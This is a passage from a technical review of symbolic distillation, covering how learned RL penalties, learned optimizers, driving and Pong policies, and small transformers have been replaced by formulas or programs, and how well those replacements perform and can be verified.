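Because tanh(x) stays close to x until it levels off, each line subtracts one quantity from another that is nearly equal near r = 1 and differs more further away. Both quantities are zero at r = 1 and have the same slope there, so the penalty and its slope are zero, as the conditions require. Taking the maximum with zero meets the remaining condition, that the penalty is never negative.

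The table gives the incentive under each rule, calculated from the formulas with ε = 0.2 for PPO. The researchers rescale advantages in each batch, so values of 1 and −1 are typical.

| Advantage | r | Incentive under PPO | Incentive under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
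| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The last row shows rollback, because the incentive is positive for an action with a negative advantage. This happens when r is below about 0.56 for A = −1 and below about 0.70 for A = −2. The two rows with r = 3 show the caution about extreme advantages, since the incentive is smaller for A = 3 than for A = 1.

Lu and colleagues compared PPO, LPO and DPO on several Brax robots, with ten runs each. They had trained LPO only on Ant, and they used the settings already chosen for PPO on each robot, which should have favored PPO. In the results, published as learning curves without tables of scores, LPO and DPO performed about equally well. Both beat PPO in most environments and varied less between runs. They also tested all three on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, using settings tuned for PPO.

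On Ant, policies trained with LPO stayed more random than PPO's throughout training, which helps an agent explore. Policies trained with DPO did too, although nobody had built this effect into DPO directly.

Lu and colleagues distilled the formula by hand and judged its match to the network by comparing heat maps, without using a program to measure the fit. LPO's heat map has sharp spikes near r = 1 for some combinations of r and A. Adding these to the formula did not improve performance, so they treated the spikes as probable artifacts of the network's design and left them out, whereas a search that rewarded fidelity to the network would have favored formulas that reproduced them.

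They warn that the method could overfit to details of the code it was built on. LPO and DPO both use Brax's version of PPO, which its developers designed for speed rather than sample efficiency.

### The same features in another learned penalty

Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave the penalty network another input, the fraction of training already completed. They trained it only on MinAtar's version of Space Invaders. It beat LPO and PPO on a wide range of MinAtar and Brax tasks, with three runs each.

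Early in training, its heat map has the rollback and optimism that Lu and colleagues found on Ant, but both have reversed by the end. The penalty then opposes increases in the probability of good actions and doesn't restrain decreases for bad ones, so the agent takes fewer risks as it runs out of time to benefit from exploring.

The early pattern appeared again after training on a very different task, so rollback and optimism are less likely to be artifacts of training on Ant, although the two studies share a lead researcher and most of the network design. The reversal also shows that DPO, whose constants never change, can describe only one stage of this more flexible rule. Jackson and colleagues presented the rule as heat maps and did not write a formula for it. The formula would have three variables instead of two, which an automated search should be able to handle.

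### A comparison of methods

Goldie and colleagues tested automated symbolic distillation on LPO and on learned optimizers, alongside other ways of producing a learning algorithm. They began with five kinds of network:

- LPO, with two underlying variables.
- No Features, an optimizer with eight inputs: the parameter, its gradient, and six running averages of past gradients.
- A version of OPEN without memory. Splitting the gradient and each average into a size and a sign, and adding a random number, gives 20 inputs.
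- OPEN with memory, which carries information from one update to the next.
- Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), also with memory, which replaces most of the agent's learning rule.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced LPG, a rule that learns both what an agent should predict and how to learn from those predictions. LPG has about 200,000 parameters, compared with about 1,000 for OPEN.

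For the networks without memory, Goldie and colleagues ran meta-learning twice, once on Ant and once on four MinAtar games. They then tested each result on ten environments: the four MinAtar games, four Brax robots, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. For OPEN with memory, they used an existing optimizer, already trained on MinAtar in other work. They trained LPG on simple grid mazes and tested it on MinAtar.

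They compared five approaches. The first used the trained network unchanged. The second and third trained a new network to copy it, one the same size and the other with layers half as wide. The fourth, symbolic distillation, used PySR to find formulas with up to 40 nodes for LPO and 60 for the optimizers. In the fifth, OpenAI's language model o3-mini proposed algorithms as code, starting from a hand-designed one and receiving the score of each attempt.

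Goldie and colleagues always chose the most accurate formula that PySR found, regardless of length, because this consistently gave better results in reinforcement learning than PySR's usual compromise between accuracy and length. In Kidger's example, longer formulas copied the network's errors and moved away from the true equations. But a learned penalty has no true equation to recover, so copying the network closely is a more sensible aim.

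The table summarises what happened for each algorithm.

| Teacher network | Inputs | Symbolic distillation | Language model's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 2 | About as good as the network | Worse on the training task, best on new ones |
| No Features | 8 | Struggled | Best |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 per step | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
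| LPG | 19 per step | Not tried | Not tried |

On LPO, all the distilled versions, including the formula, performed about as well as the network, and some did slightly better on new environments. The No Features network trained on Ant had failed to learn, so copying it could not produce a good optimizer. The No Features network trained on MinAtar was a better teacher, but the formulas distilled from it and from OPEN trained on MinAtar both produced invalid numbers on new environments.

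Copying networks into same-sized networks was safer. It rarely hurt the networks without memory, sometimes helped them on new tasks, and raised LPG's average score on new tasks. Copying OPEN with memory went badly, even when the copy was trained on sequences of 100 steps, because OPEN's memory spans an agent's entire training, which can take tens of thousands of steps.

Goldie and colleagues did not try symbolic distillation on the networks with memory. Zheng and colleagues had handled memory by giving the search the last 20 values of the gradient. Doing the same would require 19 × 20 = 380 variables for LPG and 400 for OPEN. By the earlier count, 380 variables allow about 3 × 10^16 formulas with five leaves, compared with 115,000 for two variables.

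These results fit the explanation that the search fails when there are too many inputs, but the experiments don't isolate that cause. The networks also differ in what they compute, and Goldie and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of algorithm and training task. Their 16 runs per environment measure how much agents vary, not whether another teacher network would have been easier to distill. The formula that Zheng and colleagues distilled from an optimizer worked with up to 60 numbers as input, but those included the updates that Adam would have made, so the choice of inputs may matter as much as how many there are.

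### The penalty formulas

Goldie and colleagues printed every formula they found, with constants rounded to two figures, so readers can check the results. They required the LPO formulas to use log(r) and r − 1 because both are zero at r = 1, which makes a valid penalty more likely.

The formula distilled from the Ant network is a ratio. Writing L for log(r), it is

f = (tanh(tanh²(L)) + 0.98L²) / D,

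where D is a positive number that depends on A and r and is never below 0.41. The numerator is a sum of two terms that are never negative, so the penalty is never negative either. At r = 1, L is zero and the numerator vanishes. Near that point the numerator is roughly 2L², whose slope at L = 0 is zero. The formula therefore meets all three conditions.

The published program is harder to read than this because it builds D from nested minimums, absolute values and constants such as −0.80 squared. A reader has to work through these to see that D is 0.41 for most positive advantages. For negative advantages, D grows with the size of the advantage.

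The simplified formula has rollback, since with A = −1 its incentive turns positive when r falls below about 0.79. With A = 1, it also starts pushing the probability back down when r rises above about 1.13, whereas DPO would keep pushing it up. At r = 1.5 and A = 2, the penalty is 0.6 under PPO, 0.08 under DPO and 0.74 under this formula. Formulas whose penalties differ by a factor of nearly ten can apparently all train agents well. However, Lu and Goldie's teams trained separate networks, and this comparison assumes that the printed program is the whole penalty.

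The formula distilled from the MinAtar network does not meet the conditions. It is

f = T² + tanh((r − 1)A / max(1.74, A − L)),

with a lower limit of −0.86. T is a term that is zero at r = 1 and changes in proportion to r − 1 nearby, so T² is flat there. The tanh term is the problem. When A = 1, its slope at r = 1 is 1/1.74, or 0.57, where the third condition requires zero. The penalty is also negative on one side. At r = 0.9 and A = 1, T² is 0.002 and the tanh term is −0.057, which gives a penalty of −0.055.

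Goldie and colleagues' code may replace negative values with zero after running the printed program, as LPO does with its network's output. The lower limit of −0.86 suggests that it does, because a formula imitating a penalty with no negative values would not need that limit. This would remove the negative penalty at r = 0.9, but the penalty would still rise with a slope of 0.57 as soon as r went above 1. If the code also subtracted 0.000001 first, as Lu and colleagues did, the penalty would be flat up to r = 1.0000017, and the formula would satisfy the third condition in the same technical sense as the network.

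Adding PPO's penalty back would not change this, because the penalty is zero near r = 1. The Ant formula would still meet the conditions with either addition.

A slope of 0.57 means that the penalty cancels more than half of the initial incentive to make a good action more likely. For A = 1, the incentive at r = 1 falls from 1 to 0.43. The agent still learns, and the formula performed about as well as its teacher, but the guarantee no longer holds, at least if the program runs as printed. A reader can discover this by taking one derivative, but not by looking only at the scores.

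### The optimizer formulas

The optimizer formulas have a more basic fault. An optimizer should move each parameter against its gradient, but none of the four distilled formulas, as printed, reverses its update when the gradient changes sign.

The formula for OPEN trained on Ant simplifies to approximately

update = −0.00041 − 0.00014 × (random number).

The gradient enters the full program only through the size of one running average, which can change the random term by at most about a quarter. An optimizer that followed this rule would push every parameter in the same direction at nearly the same speed, whatever the agent was doing.

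The MinAtar version of OPEN's formula uses the gradient's size but not its direction. It also uses the sign of one running average, which makes the update about 36 per cent larger when the average is positive than when it is negative. Apart from a small random term, the update never changes direction.

For No Features, the Ant formula is a small constant times tanh(exp(…)). An exponential is always positive, so this update is always positive too. The MinAtar formula comes closest to a real optimizer. It is

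update = max(0, tanh(0.00037 × (4.07 + 0.54g + the sum of four running averages))),

where g is the gradient. Without the 4.07 and the maximum with zero, this would be a form of momentum. With them, a parameter whose gradients are all zero still moves by 0.0015 at every step.

Errors like this accumulate. Under Goldie and colleagues' settings, training an agent on a MinAtar game takes about 39,000 updates, so a constant offset of 0.0015 per update would move each parameter by about 59. Network weights usually start well below 1. If no other part of the code recentres the updates, this drift could explain why the formula produced invalid numbers on new environments.

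Goldie and colleagues describe the search on OPEN as settling on simple, almost constant formulas. Their squared-error score makes this likely, because when a search can't identify which of 20 inputs matter, the safest guess is the average output, which is a constant. That guess can even have a low error if most of the network's output doesn't vary much. But an optimizer's usefulness depends entirely on the small part of its output that varies with the gradient.

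The formula for OPEN on Ant fails, but it takes only a few minutes to simplify and leaves little doubt about what went wrong. If a network ignored the gradient's sign, that would be hard to diagnose from its weights.

### Formulas from a language model

Language models can also produce readable algorithms without a teacher network. Goldie and colleagues built on DiscoPOP, an earlier system that discovers objectives for training language models on human preferences. Their language model explains each algorithm it proposes, and the researchers rated these algorithms easier to interpret than distilled formulas, which tend to contain many unexplained constants.

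For the penalty on Ant, they gave the model PPO's formula, with a score of 0.970. Its first suggestion crashed. They kept the corrected version, which scored 0.975, over the next two suggestions, which scored 0.941 and 0.630. It works like PPO on a logarithmic scale, with no penalty until log(r) passes ε in the direction that the advantage favors. Beyond that point, the penalty grows with the square of the excess. This formula meets all three conditions.

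The penalty that the model proposed for MinAtar also meets these conditions, but it does not limit how far the agent can reduce the probability of an action that looks bad. It multiplies a quantity that is never negative by the advantage, A, and replaces negative results with zero, so it is zero whenever the advantage is negative.

With OPEN's 20 inputs, the language model failed as badly as symbolic distillation, and the printed code may again explain why. The optimizer it proposed for Ant multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth, where depth runs from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, so the last layer never changes. The code also divides by a measure of how active a neuron is, plus 0.0000001, which can make the update to an inactive neuron ten million times larger.

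Goldie and colleagues conclude that asking a language model is almost always better than symbolic distillation when there is a good hand-designed algorithm to start from. The comparison favors the language model in one respect, because the researchers tuned its optimizers' learning rate separately for every test environment, while the trained networks and distilled formulas had no such setting. But o3-mini dates from January 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like the unchanging last layer.

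LPG's predictions have no fixed meaning, so the researchers had no suitable starting point to give the language model and could not use it for LPG.

### Larger learned rules

The most successful learned rule for reinforcement learning so far descends from LPG. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a population of agents in many environments with the same learning rule, and used the agents' combined experience to improve the network that computes the rule. In a commentary, *AI that develops its own algorithms*, Lehman (2025) notes that performance grew with the number of different training environments.

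Disco57, the version trained on Atari games, beat earlier hand-designed rules on those games. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of its scores, was 13.86 according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). Atari results usually use a scale on which a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on games outside its training set, and Disco103, a version trained on more varied environments, did better.

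There doesn't seem to be a published formula for either version. Oh and colleagues studied what the rule's predictions respond to and found that they identify events in the near future, such as large rewards and changes in how random the policy will be.

A formula for this rule would also be harder to interpret than DPO, which is readable partly because r and A already have meanings in reinforcement learning. A rule like LPG or Disco57 trains the agent to make predictions whose meaning the rule itself determines. Even a short, exact formula could therefore contain a term like "prediction 7", and readers couldn't learn much from it until they knew what that prediction stood for.

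Goldie and colleagues suggest two ways to extend symbolic distillation to algorithms with many inputs, but tested neither. The first is to compress the inputs with a network and then search for a formula that uses the compressed values. This would shrink the search, but the compressed values would themselves need explaining, and when Tan and colleagues tried something similar on a language model, compression caused most of the drop in performance. The second is to give a language model a distilled formula as its starting point. That might suit LPO, where the distilled formula already works and mainly needs simplifying. For OPEN, the language model would have to start from a formula that consists of a constant and some noise.

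## When does the replacement have to be a program rather than an equation?

An equation computes a result from its inputs and stores nothing for the next step. That is enough for a force law, or for a penalty that depends only on r and A, but not for a network whose output depends on an input from fifty steps earlier. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem with momentum, which takes one line in a program but a long list of weights in an equation.

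A program can store a value, choose between instructions, and repeat an instruction as often as the input requires. Its memory can also consist of a few distinct settings, called discrete states. An equation can imitate some of this by using an "if" operator for branching and writing out every step of a loop when the number of repetitions is known. But the resulting equation is long and works only for inputs that need that many repetitions.

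### A network that computes parity

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For two bits a and b, the equation a + b − 2ab gives the parity. For ten bits, one option is

(1 − (1 − 2b₁)(1 − 2b₂) … (1 − 2b₁₀)) / 2,

which works because each 1 flips the sign of the product. This formula has 63 nodes, about twice PySR's default limit, and an eleventh bit requires a new formula.

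A recurrent network can handle any length. Here is one small enough to run by hand. It reads one bit x at a time and stores a single number h, which starts at 0:

new h = max(0, h + 3x) − 2 × max(0, h + 3x − 3).

For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored number h becomes 3, 3, 0 and 3 in turn. The final output, h/3, is 1, which is correct for a string with three 1s.

The network only ever stores 0 or 3, so four rows describe everything it can do:

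| Stored h | Next bit | New h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Call the stored value 0 "state 0" (an even number of 1s so far) and the stored value 3 "state 1" (an odd number). The new state is then 1 when exactly one of the old state and the new bit is 1. Programmers call this operation "exclusive or", and Python writes it as ^. The whole network becomes:

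```
def parity(bits):
    a = 0
    for b in bits:
        a = a ^ b
    return a
```

The line inside the loop can still be written as a short equation, a + b − 2ab. The program adds the loop and the stored value. The hard part of extracting a program is therefore working out what the network stores. Once a researcher knows that, fitting the update rule is ordinary symbolic regression.

### From a recurrent network to code

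*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) automates these steps in a system called MIPS. Unlike the network above, a trained network might store values near 0.02 and 2.97 instead of exactly 0 and 3, and it may mix a meaningful quantity across several stored numbers.

MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that solves the task perfectly on a batch of 65,536 test examples. For parity, the network needed to store only one number.

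MIPS then simplifies the network. Many different sets of weights produce the same behavior, so MIPS converts the stored numbers to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. This can make the final code much easier to read. When the task was to add the last five numbers, the code extracted without this step had five variables, starting values such as 198 and 483, and lines such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". After simplification, the code passed the last five numbers along a row of five variables and added them up.

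Next, MIPS looks for discrete states in the recorded values. For example, if a network stores 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the values form clusters, it tries every way of labeling the clusters with bits and keeps the labeling that gives the shortest program.

Finally, the method builds the transition table and searches for a formula that reproduces it exactly. For bits, it compares several logical formulas and picks the shortest. For whole numbers, it tries a linear rule and then every expression of up to six symbols. It then inserts the formula into a ready-made loop.

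In a network trained to add two binary numbers, the stored values formed four clusters, which MIPS labeled with two bits. The resulting code does column addition, with one bit for the digit to write down and the other for the carry. The network learned to compute the carry from training data that contained only the numbers and their sums.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, after discarding any that their networks could not learn perfectly. It solved 32, meaning the extracted program made no errors. The table shows some of the tasks.

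| Kind of task | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a recent number | All 6 | None |
| Adding recent numbers | All 6 | None |
| Parity | Last two bits, last three bits, all bits | Last four bits |
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total, keeping only the remainder | Division by 3 | Division by 4 to 8 |
| Minimum, maximum or most common number | None | All 5 |
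| Dividing a binary number by 3, 5 or 7 | None | All 3 |

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure in MIPS. Sometimes noise in the stored values makes a few entries in the transition table wrong. A person could guess the rule from such a table, but a search for an exact match finds nothing. In other cases, such as finding the most common number, the network stores a continuous quantity, so there is no finite table to fit. Momentum is also a continuous quantity, so MIPS in its present form would probably fail on a learned optimizer that uses it.

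Even correct programs can be hard to read. For one task, MIPS produced a formula with four clauses joined by "or", which simplifies to "a ^ (b and c)".

For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, one pair of ten-number lists per task and three attempts to write the program. It solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS did not, while MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2024, so a current one would probably solve many more.

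### Testing for exact agreement

A program for a discrete task can be exactly right, and people can verify this. For parity, they only need to check the four rows of the table. If those rows are correct and the state is correct after some number of bits, it is also correct after the next bit, so the program works for strings of any length.

Michaud and colleagues similarly translated the binary adder's code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and added the necessary assertions by hand. Dafny verified that the code agrees with ordinary addition for every pair of ten-bit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could also try them all.

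Equations fitted to continuous data don't allow this kind of check. Their constants are nearly always slightly off, so researchers measure the error on a sample of points and decide whether it is small enough. But with continuous fitting, a slightly wrong table of numbers still gives a roughly correct formula, while with MIPS it can mean no usable program.

### Imitating a policy with a decision tree

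A reinforcement-learning policy can also be the teacher network. A simple replacement is a decision tree, which is a series of questions where each answer leads to another question or to an action. One question might be "is the pole leaning more than two degrees to the right?"

A tree fitted to recordings of the teacher's behavior will make small mistakes that lead to situations the teacher never encountered. It has no examples from those situations, so it is likely to make bigger mistakes there. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving program that steers into a wall. A teacher that drives well never does this, so recordings of its laps don't show how to recover.

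An earlier method called DAGGER solves this by training the student on the situations it reaches itself:

1. Record the teacher's behavior and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree act, and record each situation it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would have taken in each one.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weighting to this procedure and called the result VIPER. Many teachers can estimate the total future reward from each possible action. VIPER subtracts the value of the worst action from the value of the teacher's choice, and samples training examples in proportion to the difference. For example, if the task is to balance a pole on a cart, the two values might be 200 and 199 when the pole is upright, so the weight is 1. When the pole is about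 to fall, they might be 200 and 20, so the weight is 180. A small tree can then use its few questions on the states where a wrong action would lose the most reward.

The weighting led to a much smaller tree on the Atari game Pong, where the tree received positions and speeds instead of images. VIPER matched the teacher's perfect score with 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967. For the pole, three nodes were enough, one for a test and two for actions. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

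### What the trees made it possible to prove

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because software can prove properties of them. They built a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and the player's paddle. The game's rules and the tree are both piecewise linear, so the claim "the paddle never misses" becomes a large set of inequalities that a standard solver can check. The solver only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

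VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and scored perfectly in tests. But the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding a question at the top of the tree. A slightly longer paddle also fixed it, though that changes the game instead of the policy. In both cases, the solver then proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The original network didn't lose from that position, but the researchers had no way to check whether it lost from others.

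The tree and the network both got perfect scores on cart-pole by keeping the pole from falling for the whole test, but neither was stable, meaning neither reliably brought the system back to rest. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to use a classical engineering controller as the teacher instead of the network.

The stability proof relies on an approximation of the physics, and a separate proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps. For the real Atari game, the researchers had no equations describing the game, so they could prove only that small changes to particular situations would not change the tree's action. Each of these checks took under three seconds. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four comparable checks and ran out of time on the fifth.

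A tree that software can check may still be too large for a person to follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people can't work through a deep tree's calculations themselves. Some of the size may be avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

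### Short programs that drive a car

Verma and colleagues wanted programs that people could read. The programs had to steer and accelerate a simulated racing car using 29 sensors. The search was restricted to programs built from PID controllers, a standard engineering tool that combines the current error, the sum of recent errors, and how fast the error is changing. It had to find the constants, which sensors to use, and when to switch between controllers. Like VIPER, it imitated a trained network and kept adding situations that the program itself had reached to its data.

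One of the resulting programs for acceleration uses only two sensors. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the center line, and 0.40 otherwise. It also sums the last five errors, so it has a short memory as well as a branch.

The table shows average lap times on the two training tracks, in minutes and seconds. "None" means the search found no program within twelve hours that could complete the race.

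| Driver | Speedway | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program, no branches allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program, no teacher network | 2:07.09 | None |
| Program, not trained on its own situations | None | None |

The program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 per cent slower on the harder one. Training the program on the situations it reached itself was essential. Branching mattered much less, saving 0.04 seconds on one track and about six seconds on the other. In this case, a single controller with a little memory was nearly enough.

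The program finished every race on four tracks that neither it nor the network had trained on, while the network crashed every time. When its two essential sensors failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 meters on the speedway before crashing, compared with 21 for the network. Restricting the program to PID controllers probably explains much of this, because it rules out the abrupt steering that the network had learned.

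The proofs were less impressive than those for Pong. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings change very little over several steps, the acceleration command changes by at most 0.49. They also proved limits on the size of the commands, but acknowledged that the limits weren't very useful because the simulator already cuts off extreme values. Neither proof includes the car or the track, so neither shows the car will stay on the road.

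A later method, in *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022), also trained on situations the program itself encountered. It produced simple programs for swinging up a pendulum that did almost as well as the original policies.

### Extracting programs from transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to turn into programs because they process a whole sequence at once. For each position in the text, their attention heads assign weights to the positions it can use and collect information from them in proportion to those weights. Other layers then transform the result at each position separately.

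RASP is a programming language with instructions for these operations. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates a trained transformer into a version of RASP and then shortens the program. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace the network's normalization steps, which rescale its internal values. But the translation is far too long to read before it is shortened. For a four-layer network trained to find the most common character in a string, it was 16,201,616 lines long.

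To shorten the program, the researchers remove instructions that barely affect the predictions and, where they can, replace tables of numbers with simple operations such as "find the matching character". For the task of finding the most common character, three lines remained, which count each character and output the one with the highest count. A one-layer network trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

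Another network learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The program that replaces it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. For 22 tasks, they had a network that still worked on the longer strings, and they extracted programs for 17 of these tasks. They extracted none for the six tasks where the networks failed on the longer strings. They interpret this to mean that a network relying on a collection of separate tricks has no short program to find.

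This is plausible, but the method can miss a program that exists. It worked for brackets nested 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for depth 3, where the normalization steps could not be made linear. The criterion for success is also looser than for MIPS. A program has to match the network at every position on at least 90 per cent of the test strings, so it may be wrong on up to one string in ten.

The networks in these experiments were small, and each had learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could become a simple program, though parts of one might.

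### Programs written by a language model

Language models can write code that imitates part of a network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for every attention head in four models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of each head's strongest attention weights on sample stories and asked it for a Python function that predicts the weights from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they had 1,664 programs, for about $150 in total.

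They scored each program by its overlap with the head's real weights. To calculate the overlap, they took the smaller of the two values at each position and divided the sum of these by the sum of the larger values. If a head assigns weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two words and the program assigns 0.5 and 0.5, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. With the best program chosen for each head, the overlap averaged 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for the larger Llama-3B.

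The program that fitted a head best was usually written for a different head (95.8 per cent of the time in GPT-2). Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It also suggests that the language model often missed what was particular to the head it was describing. Many of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first word, and one generic program can imitate all of them fairly well.

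The researchers also put the programs into the models, replacing the attention weights but leaving the rest of each head intact. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose by as little as 16 per cent on average. Many attention heads contribute so little that removing them does almost no harm, so the researchers compared the programs with deleting the same heads. The programs did better than deletion at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama they did no better until about a quarter of the heads were affected. Since the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, a high overlap can mean that a head was easy to imitate because it did very little.

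*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) applies a similar idea to people as well as machines. A language model receives a program for a grid puzzle and an answer someone gave, and edits the program until it produces that answer. Matching one answer is much weaker evidence than matching a network on thousands of inputs, because many different programs could produce the same grid. A program can also pass with up to two cells wrong if the grid has ten or more, so as much as a fifth of the answer may not match.

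## How often does the formula perform as well as the network?

Nobody has measured how often symbolic distillation works in general. A few studies report something like a success rate, but they count different things. Michaud and colleagues solved 32 of 62 tasks, not counting the tasks that their networks couldn't learn. Huang and colleagues succeeded on 17 of 22 tasks, or 17 of 28 if the tasks on which their networks failed are included. In the particle experiments by Tan and colleagues, symbolic regression found the right form of the force law for 30 of 40 message numbers. The rate was 8 out of 8 for the bottleneck networks and 4 out of 8 for the KL networks, so the total depends mostly on which networks the researchers included.

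To measure fairly how often the formula performs as well as the network, researchers would fix the list of teacher networks in advance and report every failure. They would also train several teacher networks for each problem and run the search more than once, because both training and search involve chance. Goldie and colleagues had only one teacher network per case, which is normal in meta-learning because training takes so much compute.

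They would also put the formula into the system without retuning it and compare it with the teacher network on the same test. Zheng and colleagues' ResNet-50 result could not count because there is no score for the teacher network.

### The reported cases

The table lists cases in which researchers replaced a network with a formula or program and measured the result. "Inputs" is the number of variables available to the search.

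| Teacher network | Study | Inputs | Fidelity (R²) | Task performance, network → formula | Constants refitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning penalty (LPO) | Goldie and colleagues | 2 | Not given | About equal | No |
| Dark-matter halos | Cranmer and colleagues | At least 2 | Not given | Error 0.063 → 0.081 on familiar halos, 0.142 → 0.089 on the densest | Yes |
| Lorenz system | Tan and colleagues | 3 | Not given | Error 8.2 → 15.7 on the original path, but lower than the network's on 200 new paths | No |
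| Gravity in the solar system | Lemos and colleagues | 5 | Not given | Formula's orbits more accurate | No |
| No Features optimizer | Goldie and colleagues | 8 | Not given | Struggled, with invalid numbers on new tasks | No |
| OPEN optimizer without memory | Goldie and colleagues | 20 | Not given | Failed | No |
| LSTM optimizer | Zheng and colleagues | 20 | About 0.5 | Loss 0.19 → 0.33 | No |
| Racing-car driver | Verma and colleagues | 29 | Not given | Lap 54 → 62 seconds on the easy track, 110 → 159 on the hard one | No |
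| One language-model layer | Tan and colleagues | 32 | Not given | Perplexity 10.79 → 11.24 | No |
| RP optimizer | Zheng and colleagues | Up to 40 | 0.93 or 0.94 | Loss 0.12 → 0.14 | No |
| Small RP optimizer, used on ResNet-50 | Zheng and colleagues | Up to 60 | 0.88 | Network not tested, formula 91.3% | No (95.4% after refitting) |

The R² values for the LSTM and RP optimizers describe networks of the same design as those whose losses appear beside them, but possibly not the same networks. Most of the fidelity column is empty because researchers usually report either how well the formula fits or how well it works, but not both. These cases don't show how closely a formula must fit the network to be good enough to use.

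### Does the number of inputs predict success?

The formula seems to perform as well as the network in the cases at the top of the table. With five inputs or fewer, it matched or beat the network on at least one test. In Goldie and colleagues' three cases, the formula also does steadily worse as the number of inputs rises from 2 to 8 to 20.

The optimizers in the last two rows don't fit the pattern. The RP formula lost little with up to 40 inputs, while the LSTM formula did much worse than its teacher with 20, probably because its inputs were raw gradients. The last formula in the table is also a weighted sum of clipped inputs, which is much easier to find than a formula in which 20 variables interact.

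Tan and colleagues tested SLIME, which fits a formula around a single data point, on networks with different numbers of inputs. They trained one network to predict Californian house prices from eight inputs and fitted formulas around five houses. On new points near each house, three of the five formulas had an R² below zero, so they did worse than always predicting the local average. For a breast-cancer network with 30 inputs, all five formulas agreed with the network's diagnosis at every nearby test point. The comparison is imperfect because a yes-or-no answer is easier to match than a price, especially if all the nearby points have the same answer. But it gives no sign that the formulas work better when the network has fewer inputs.

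A large number of inputs is therefore a reasonable warning sign, because the search space grows very quickly as inputs are added. But whether a few of the inputs, or a simple sum of them, carry most of the information seems to matter more. The table can't settle this, because it has only 11 rows and in most of the cases with few inputs, researchers had also designed the network around a known structure.

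### Why a close match can still fail

When a formula's output affects its next input, as in a simulation or an optimizer, errors feed back into later steps.

Suppose that each step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps, the total error is

e(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = e(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1), or ne if a = 1.

With e = 0.01 and n = 50, the final error is about 0.1 if a = 0.9, 0.5 if a = 1, and 11.6 if a = 1.1. The formula is equally accurate at each step in all three cases, so the difference comes from the system around it.

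In a chaotic system such as the Lorenz equations, small errors grow, so a is above 1 on average and every approximate formula eventually leaves the true path. Ordinary optimizers are usually in the first group, because if one update overshoots, the next gradient points back. This helps to explain how a formula with an R² of 0.88 could still train ResNet-50. But an optimizer formula that never reverses its update, like those that Goldie and colleagues found, cannot correct an overshoot.

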